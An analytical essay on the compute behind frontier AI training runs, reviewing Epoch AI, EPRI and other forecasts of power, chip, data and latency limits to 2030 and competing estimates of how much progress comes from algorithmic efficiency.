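| Possible limit | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run this allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
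| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected developers to reach the power limit first and the chip limit second.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With its share of cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. By 2030, however, chips would probably do four times as much work per watt, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic would double that again, and runs would last three times as long. The power requirement would therefore grow by a factor of only

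5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200,

to roughly 6 gigawatts. A developer would have trouble getting that much at one site, but Epoch AI expected American data centers to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. If ordinary computing took 60 of these, 30 would be left for AI. A company with a third of that capacity could run about 8 gigawatts of chips on a single model, provided it set aside 80 percent of its share for the purpose.

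Delays would be a bigger difficulty than cost in supplying power. Even if developers paid for all the power plants themselves, the cost of power in 2030 would be only about 40 percent of what they spent on GPUs. But transmission lines take about ten years to build, and new American power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so chipmakers would have to produce around 100 million in all. It expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, limited by packaging and memory. In its median forecast, a single developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, five times what the run needed.

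Data was the most uncertain limit. According to a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the best model for its compute by using about 20 training tokens for each parameter. With D tokens, the model then has D ÷ 20 parameters, and

C ≈ 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

Thirty times as much data therefore supports 900 times as much compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the whole indexed web had about 500 trillion. Epoch AI expected developers to make up the difference by adding images and video and by training on the same data several times.

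Epoch AI left synthetic (AI-generated) data out of its forecast because the evidence was mixed. In principle, a developer could have a model reason step by step and then train a larger model on its answers. Reasoning this way takes about ten times as much compute and gives answers as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data would take about as much compute as training the larger model.

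### The latency limit

Buying more chips cannot remove every delay in training. Training processes data in batches, and each batch must finish before the next can start because it changes the model's parameters. Chips can process the tokens within a batch in parallel, but they must work through the model's layers in order, first forward and then backward. Each layer needs four successive matrix multiplications in each direction. Each multiplication, including the exchange of results between the chips in a server, takes at least 13.7 microseconds, so each layer adds at least about 110 microseconds (8 × 13.7) to every batch.

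Larger batches would mean fewer rounds of waiting, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the model very little. Epoch AI assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, the rumored size for GPT-4. A model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. To finish in nine months, the developer would have to process a batch every tenth of a second. If each layer takes 120 microseconds, that is enough time for about 840 layers. Epoch AI calculated that this was the largest model a developer could train in nine months under these assumptions, and that training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

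In practice, the largest models also need servers to exchange results, which can raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer. But larger models can probably learn from larger batches. After allowing for both, Epoch AI put the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the size of the run it considered feasible by 2030.

### Training at several sites

The 2023 comment assumed that a developer needs a single, ever larger supercomputer. If a developer can divide a run among data centers, it needs less power at each one. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites combine their results before starting the next.

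Distance slows this exchange surprisingly little. In Epoch AI's example, an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber-optic cable connects data centers across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around it, and each update requires two trips. In 300 days the sites could still complete about 240 million updates, enough for a training run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Bandwidth matters more, because the sites have to send changes for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, the best single network switch available in 2024 would take about five seconds per update, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With 8 to 32 switches for each pair of sites, and the faster switches that Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit would be between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The additional cables and switches would cost little compared with the chips.

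Developers already train this way on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini models at data centers in separate metropolitan areas, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. Google has also reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters.

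Companies are still planning enormous single sites. EPRI suggests that they may not yet have run out of places with good grid connections, and that distributed training involves engineering problems they would rather avoid. It also warns that distributed training can't make compute grow indefinitely, because developers still have to pay for all the chips.

Epoch AI's 2024 study assessed what was feasible and did not address that problem, except to note that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even part of their work might justify trillions of dollars of investment.

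### If past trends continue

Three forecasts from 2025 mainly extend past growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that trends will continue unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By 2030 the largest training run would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, more than the largest AI cluster of 2020 could have done in 3,000 years. The run would need about 10 gigawatts of power and a cluster costing some $200 billion. *AI in 2030* describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models in 2025, but it is only 200 times the estimate for Grok 4.

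Epoch AI considered investment the largest uncertainty. It thought companies' plans already covered the clusters needed until 2028, and that spending after that would depend on whether AI earned enough. It did not expect inference to crowd out training, because a developer can usually cut inference compute tenfold, with no loss of quality, by using ten times as much for training. For example, a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same output by using 10 for each, which reduces the total from 101 units to 20. About half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to R&D, which fits this argument.

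EPRI was interested in what all this would mean for the grid. It calculated the yearly growth in a training run's power requirement as

power growth = compute growth ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency).

If each year compute grows fourfold, runs last 26 percent longer and chips do 40 percent more work per watt, power demand grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3. EPRI expected somewhat faster growth, about 2.6-fold a year, because it doubted that runs could keep getting longer so quickly. The largest runs used about 100 megawatts in early 2025. If their demand grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, they would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. EPRI did not model whether power companies could deliver that much, and it thought the high end less likely to be achievable.

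*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per cluster and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The paper projected that by June 2030 the leading cluster would have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the buildings. It also predicted that power would become the main constraint and push developers toward distributed training.

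Clusters have thus grown more slowly than the compute in the largest training runs. Longer runs made up much of the difference, but runs can't keep getting longer for much longer. If durations kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030. According to research that EPRI cites, a run of more than about 14 or 15 months makes no sense, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish at the same time with a better model. Most developers stop well short of that. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at about two months. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must build clusters faster or accept slower growth in training compute.

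The three forecasts agree closely on power and cost, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI wrote the first, supplied data and graphs for the second, and employed some of the people who wrote the third. All three rely on largely the same records of past models and clusters.

### Waiting for returns

Edelman, whose survey prompted the 2023 comment, later made her own case that compute growth would slow. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), she and Anson Ho, a colleague at Epoch AI, argued that investors would expand compute in steps, and that longer construction times would delay each new investment. Nobody knows how much a vastly larger cluster would earn. The second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, and a cluster a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times more. Edelman and Ho therefore expected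 investors to expand by perhaps a factor of ten, see what customers pay for the results, and then decide on the next step. Investors have to wait longer for those results when the expansion is larger.

Epoch AI estimated how lead times depend on the amount that a developer invests in compute:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
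| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In the last row of the table, the developer orders so many chips that someone else has to build the factory. From the first row to the last, investment rises 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

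Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. They took the growth rate to be 2.2-fold a year. A trillion-dollar cluster is 67 times larger, which at that rate takes

log 67 ÷ log 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,

or until late 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035.

The delay reaches five years only if it accumulates, with investors waiting again at every stage. A 67-fold increase is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so lead times would be 1.8 years longer by the end. If OpenAI lost that time just once, it would have the cluster in 2032.

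Suppose each round of investment multiplies OpenAI's compute by 2.2 and originally takes a year. One round is about a third of a tenfold step, so each round takes about four months longer than the one before. Measured at the middle of each round, the extra waits are roughly 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 months. The final third of a round adds another 7, for a total of nearly five years. In general, the accumulated delay is about

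a × S × T ÷ 2,

where a is the lead time added by each tenfold step, S the number of steps, and T the time the expansion would have taken on trend. The division by two is there because the extra wait starts at zero and grows steadily. For OpenAI this gives 1 × 1.8 × 5.3 ÷ 2, or just under five years.

The trillion-dollar cluster's arrival date is sensitive to a, the growth in lead time per tenfold step, and Epoch AI is inconsistent about its value. Its main estimate is a year, but near the end of the article it suggests that the growth might be "4 months instead of 8 months". The cluster would arrive in 2034 if a is eight months and in 2032 if it is four. The table supports a year better than eight months, but several of its entries are rough guesses.

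Edelman and Ho acknowledged that better benchmarks might show investors the value of a model before customers do, and that builders can sometimes beat normal lead times, as SpaceXAI did with Colossus. They also applied their argument to a developer's whole stock of compute rather than to single training runs, so developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

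### Results by late 2026

Forecasts of physical supply have been somewhat low so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected a leading cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Meta's largest site had 760,000 in May, and companies' plans for 2027 and 2028 also exceeded the projections. The projections are clearly on the low side, though the comparison isn't exact because they measure performance in 16-bit arithmetic and the record of sites uses 8-bit.

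The supply of chips has also grown faster than the forecasts required. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that installed computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year. Capacity tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require that many.

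The 2024 study was less accurate about power and about which limits would be tightest. Its central estimate implies that the best-supplied American company would have about 10 gigawatts for AI in 2030 (a third of 30). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI alone now plans to have at least that much in 2027, but similar plans have fallen behind schedule. OpenAI intended to have 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene in 2026, but only 0.3 were operating in April. Memory was probably a tighter limit than power in 2026, though the study had named memory and packaging as the main obstacles to making more chips.

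Investors have funded faster compute growth than Edelman and Ho expected. The pair derived their growth rate of 2.2-fold a year from OpenAI's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. By their argument, growth should have slowed to just under twofold in the following year. But OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's newer estimates, and the company then planned to triple its spending in 2026.

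With threefold growth instead of 2.2-fold, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars of compute in spring 2029 if lead times did not lengthen. If each tenfold increase still added a year to lead times, the formula would delay that date by 3.5 years, to late 2032. Changing only the growth rate moves the forecast date by about three years.

Investors did not wait, partly because sales were strong. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's run-rate revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew even faster. *AI in 2030* had extrapolated revenue growth of two- to threefold a year. The hyperscalers' capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as Epoch AI had projected. Anthropic's lenders provided money before the sales came in.

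One good year does not refute the lead-time argument, because the delay it predicts in the first round is only about two months, which is easy to miss. The predicted delay becomes serious only when developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars and need new chip factories. Memory makers are already responding slowly, as the argument predicts, and OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply slower growth in power capacity than before. However, Epoch AI had used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a four- to five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected a very large part of the site to be running in January 2028.

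### The largest known training runs

The best test of these forecasts would be a list of the largest training runs, but the public record has become thin.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, record training compute grew about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.3-fold a year. This fits the trend the forecasters used. Grok 4 exceeded the 2024 study's projection of a run of just under 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025.

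Much less is known about what came after Grok 4. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg tracks the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and describes the growth as still exponential, but warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain. The leading closed models of 2026 may have no public estimate. EPRI adds that developers rarely say when a run began, so even good records are at least several months behind.

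To stay on the 2024 schedule, the largest run would have had to reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, a little over twice the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI could have done that much computation in about a month with all the chips it had at the end of 2025, running at typical training efficiency. If no one has trained such a model, a more likely reason than a shortage of chips is that developers preferred to use them for experiments and customers, or saw better uses for compute than one enormous run. OpenAI had probably already made that choice with GPT-5.

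A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is still 400 times larger than Grok 4's. To reach that size by the end of 2030, developers would have to triple the compute of the largest run each year from July 2025. If Grok 4's run were still the largest in November 2026, they would have to increase it about 4.3-fold a year from then on. That would match the growth rate of the five years before Grok 4, but with far more expensive machines.

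### Forecasts of a slowdown

Even forecasters who extend the trend don't expect it to last. EPRI thinks that fourfold growth must slow "almost certainly by the 2030s" unless AI transforms the economy, because the cost and power needs of the largest runs roughly double each year and would grow a thousandfold in a decade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending to work out how a slowdown would delay AI's progress on longer tasks.

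The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks new compute and better engineering will sustain progress for a while. He is more worried about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent improvement, because it is limited to skills whose results a computer can check.

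Ord's argument is about how much compute improves models, not how much of it companies can get. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes ten years. If customers hardly notice the difference, investors will stop paying for larger runs, however many chips factories can make. But a small reduction in error can make a model reliable enough for a task it used to fail, and revenue growth in 2026 suggests that customers found such improvements valuable.

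*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, considers what would happen if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Each year, better hardware would still give developers about 1.4 times as much compute for the same money, and better algorithms would make each unit of compute about three times as effective. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. By Ord's measure, halving the error would take a little under ten years, compared with five and a half if training compute also kept growing fourfold a year. Better algorithms would account for about three-quarters of the slower progress.

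## How much progress comes from software

The estimate that better algorithms would supply three-quarters of progress once investment levels off rests on one number, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers obtain such numbers by fixing a level of performance and finding the least training compute that reached it at different dates. If the requirement falls from F₁ to F₂ in t years, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

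(F₁ ÷ F₂)^(1/t).

The 25-fold saving on AlexNet's task over six years works out to about 1.7-fold a year (25^(1/6)). Language models have probably improved faster, but estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Few developers publish their training compute, and few models from different years have taken the same tests, so every estimate relies on assumptions to fill large gaps in the data.

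### The threefold estimate

The figure of three goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law for the prediction error, or loss:

loss = L₀ + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β.

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and L₀ is the lowest error any model can reach. The other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, as if newer models had more parameters and training tokens than they really do. The yearly increase that best fits the data is the rate of software progress.

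Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). Over the nine years to 2023, such gains would compound to a factor of 22,000, while the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the combined gain is 42 percent. When they compared particular pairs of models, algorithms accounted for only 5 to 40 percent of the reduction in loss. They also warn that their data contain no actual case of a 22,000-fold, or even a 10,000-fold, reduction in compute.

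The method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If the developers with the best techniques also train the largest models, some of the gains from those techniques are attributed to compute, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the best techniques belong to developers with little compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, by someone who worked on the study, concedes that because of this problem the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

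The study is also limited to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns that model into a useful assistant, has since become a much larger source of improvement.

### The sixfold estimate

Developers now judge models by tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but the best models soon score close to 100 percent on each test, and it stops telling them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, then chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores through the formula

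score = σ(s × (c − d)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 a year.

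The next step was to separate software from compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that

c = k × ln F + q,

where F is training compute, q is the quality of the software, and k says how much capability a developer gains from more compute alone. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation in several sizes with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. After they subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of leading models, q still rose by 0.297 a year. A developer that wanted the same improvement from compute alone would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times, as much of it every year.

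Software's contribution is thus whatever compute cannot explain, so any error in k causes an error in the software estimate. The Llama 2 models alone give a gain of fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the intervals across the three generations range from no gain to 50-fold. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have more compute and better software, and the method attributes the gains from both to compute.

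Sixfold is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it is based on only a dozen Llama models. It does include some of the gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

### Catching up

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an old result falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, its author fitted a line to the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any before them. The median line showed compute requirements falling 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by his confidence in each line gave nearly 60-fold.

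The individual lines showed declines ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold per year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader attributed the high estimate to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their quality. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year, while the author expected 20-fold. By the end, they disagreed more about how far to trust the method than about the rate.

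Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high numbers easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. At that rate, training efficiency would improve 40-fold in a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers, which offsets some of the saving in training.

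Matching an old result is easier than setting a new record. Developers who come later know that the result is possible, and often roughly how the leader got it. They can also use distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the compute. But a developer can't distill a model that nobody has trained yet. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, developers can use distillation to reproduce that run's abilities with less compute, but they don't learn from it how to get better abilities from 10²⁵ FLOP.

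Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Economists often measure researchers in units of output, which implies that they could. Tadepalli thinks cheap copies of a weaker AI model are an equally poor substitute for a stronger one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that compute mattered most for the leading models, while better methods mattered most for small ones. The study estimated how much of 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, the release date, the developer and the individual model. Compute accounted for an estimated 77 percent of the performance of the best model in the first part of the data and 88 percent for the best in the last part,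 GPT-4.5. Among the major developers, better methods, some shared across the field and some kept secret, cut the compute needed to pass a low score 50-fold.

Mertens and colleagues overstate the growth of compute among the leading models because the best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, which was much smaller than GPT-4, released around the same time. They report that the compute behind the top models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, but the largest known training run grew only about 20-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025. They also estimate that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. If compute rose 20-fold, software accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, almost the same share as in the 2024 study.

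### What counts as software

Epoch AI's essay gives reason to doubt that cleverer mathematics explains most of these gains, although they are usually called algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out nearly six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the newer model would be almost a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

Better data probably accounts for a large part of the difference. Early developers trained on raw web text, while developers now filter it, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models had learned to use data more efficiently or had simply received better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes scale-dependent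 innovations, which save more compute in larger training runs. These may also account for part of the measured gain.

Distillation and synthetic data also make software progress harder to measure. Researchers normally count the compute used to train the student model and leave out the teacher's. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, owe much of their quality to synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues rate Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers, but part of that advantage may come from compute that someone else spent on a larger model.

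Post-training raises a similar problem. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 30 would. It also cites estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. But these models use more compute each time they answer, so a method that counts only training compute treats the whole improvement as a gain in efficiency.

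The main estimates therefore measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | Not given per year |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 |
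| Epoch AI's essay | Its author's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200, around the author's best guess of 20 |

Several other figures are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 study with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using models, and remarks on how well they agree. The agreement is weak support for any one number, because an executive's guess, the loss on Wikipedia text and the price of an answer are largely unrelated.

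### Software's share of the growth

If training compute grows by a factor of g_C in a year and efficiency by g_A, software's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln g_A ÷ (ln g_C + ln g_A).

Software supplies more than half of progress whenever efficiency grows faster than compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, so by these estimates software supplies more than half only near the top of the efficiency range.

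Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and software's share of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 1.10 ÷ 2.71, or 41 percent. Suppose compute growth then slows to 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's stock of AI chips, which will eventually limit frontier developers. Software's share rises to 55 percent, even though software is improving no faster. Total growth falls by about a quarter, from 2.71 to 2.01, and a tenfold increase in effective compute takes nearly 14 months instead of ten.

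The table repeats the calculation for other rates of software progress.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Software's share if compute grows 5-fold | Growth in effective compute | Software's share if compute grows 2.5-fold | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 10-fold | 43% | 5-fold |
| 3-fold | 41% | 15-fold | 55% | 7.5-fold |
| 6-fold | 53% | 30-fold | 66% | 15-fold |
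| 10-fold | 59% | 50-fold | 72% | 25-fold |

If efficiency grows sixfold a year, software already supplies slightly more than half of total growth. A slowdown in compute raises that share to two-thirds and reduces total growth by a fifth. The 2023 comment's claim about software was true even while compute was growing quickly if efficiency grows six- or tenfold a year, but if efficiency grows threefold, the claim becomes true only when progress slows.

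MIRI's figures don't belong in this table because they measure how much less compute developers need each year to repeat what someone has already done. With a 60-fold yearly gain, software would account for 72 percent of the growth even if compute grew fivefold.

If efficiency gains also slow when researchers have less compute for experiments, total growth falls by more than the table shows, and software's share of that growth rises by less.

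### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. If GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI judged, it is a rare case of a flagship model that improved through software alone. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter on MIRI's post gives about 2 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has confirmed neither figure, and the commenter's is rough, but if both are about right, GPT-5's training run used about half as much compute.

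On the scale that combines 38 benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting. This gain of 0.56 took less than six months and equals a year of normal progress at the frontier.

Most of that difference comes from reasoning. OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024, and it scores 2.28, well above GPT-4.5. Its successor o3 reached 2.51 in the spring of 2025, so GPT-5 added only 0.14 to OpenAI's best result. Every model that set a record on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI could improve its models more by training a moderately sized one to reason than by enlarging one that didn't, and a smaller model was also cheaper to serve.

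The comparison still understates how much compute OpenAI needed. GPT-5 uses extra compute when it reasons, which estimates of training compute don't include. Earlier models may also have helped to train later ones. According to Epoch AI's essay, there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4.5's large training run, which looked like a disappointment, contributed to some of the later progress.

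Comparing how much compute different models need to reach the same performance can easily give a misleading rate of software progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute. If that were a trend, a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The gap reflects a difference between the two companies' methods, and the same may be true of many smaller jumps that researchers interpret as progress over time.

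Epoch AI predicted, with good reason, that GPT-6 would not repeat the drop in compute. Training models to reason was new in 2024 and began with small runs, so OpenAI could expand it many times over without a larger cluster. That gets harder as the runs approach the size of the clusters available. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but this doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because benchmark scores don't measure how much compute went into a model.

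### The case against giant training runs

Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers starts from a disappointing OpenAI model. He doesn't name it, but his dates fit only GPT-4.5. He helped support a massive training run at Microsoft before joining the data company VAST.

Part of his argument is about engineering. Developers trained the largest models on the newest chips, with new processors, network cards and software around them, so rare faults that nobody had seen before appeared mid-run. Specialists had to watch the machines day and night for weeks or months. A run could also go wrong because of the data or the model's design, which might force the developer to discard weeks of work.

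The other part is about the cost of serving customers. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Lockwood assumes that GPT-4o fitted on one server with eight H100s and that OpenAI's profit margins on the two models were similar. GPT-4.5 would then have needed about 15 × 8 = 120 GPUs to answer a single prompt. The first reasoning model was probably trained on an older and smaller cluster, though Lockwood infers this from release dates and from what Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce.

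He also had data from about two dozen recent training runs, which suggested to him that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models in hours or days. With ten times as many GPUs, a month-long run takes three days and costs about the same, and developers can spot a bad design much sooner. He attributes the newest giant clusters mostly to sunk cost, since companies planned them years earlier. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out.

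Lockwood says his account mixes fact, extrapolation and opinion. Sunk cost explains Fairwater better than it explains commitments companies made after GPT-4.5 disappointed, such as Anthropic's $50 billion plan and the hyperscalers' larger budgets for 2026.

Reasoning also needs a great deal of compute. Reinforcement learning requires running the model many times on each task. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* describes Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, as a model with a lot of post-training compute. Reasoning models also need compute after training, because they write long chains of steps for every customer. The newer Qwen model was more expensive to use than one trained with ten times its compute.

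Lockwood and his critics can both be right, because he is mainly discussing single clusters. Attempts at separate tasks require less communication between chips than pre-training does, so a developer can probably spread much of this work over several ordinary clusters. Demand for chips then keeps growing, but developers have less reason to build one enormous machine. That would weaken the 2023 comment's first claim, that supercomputers were the bottleneck, more than it would weaken the view that compute matters.

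### What the capability index can settle

Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the scale with 38 benchmarks but has larger numbers and regular updates. It scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by 16 points in 13 months, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress at the frontier had not visibly slowed, despite the disappointment with GPT-4.5 and the shortage of chips.

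Progress may have sped up several months before the rise of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities improved by 0.35 a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterward. But their test for accelerations is unreliable, since it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

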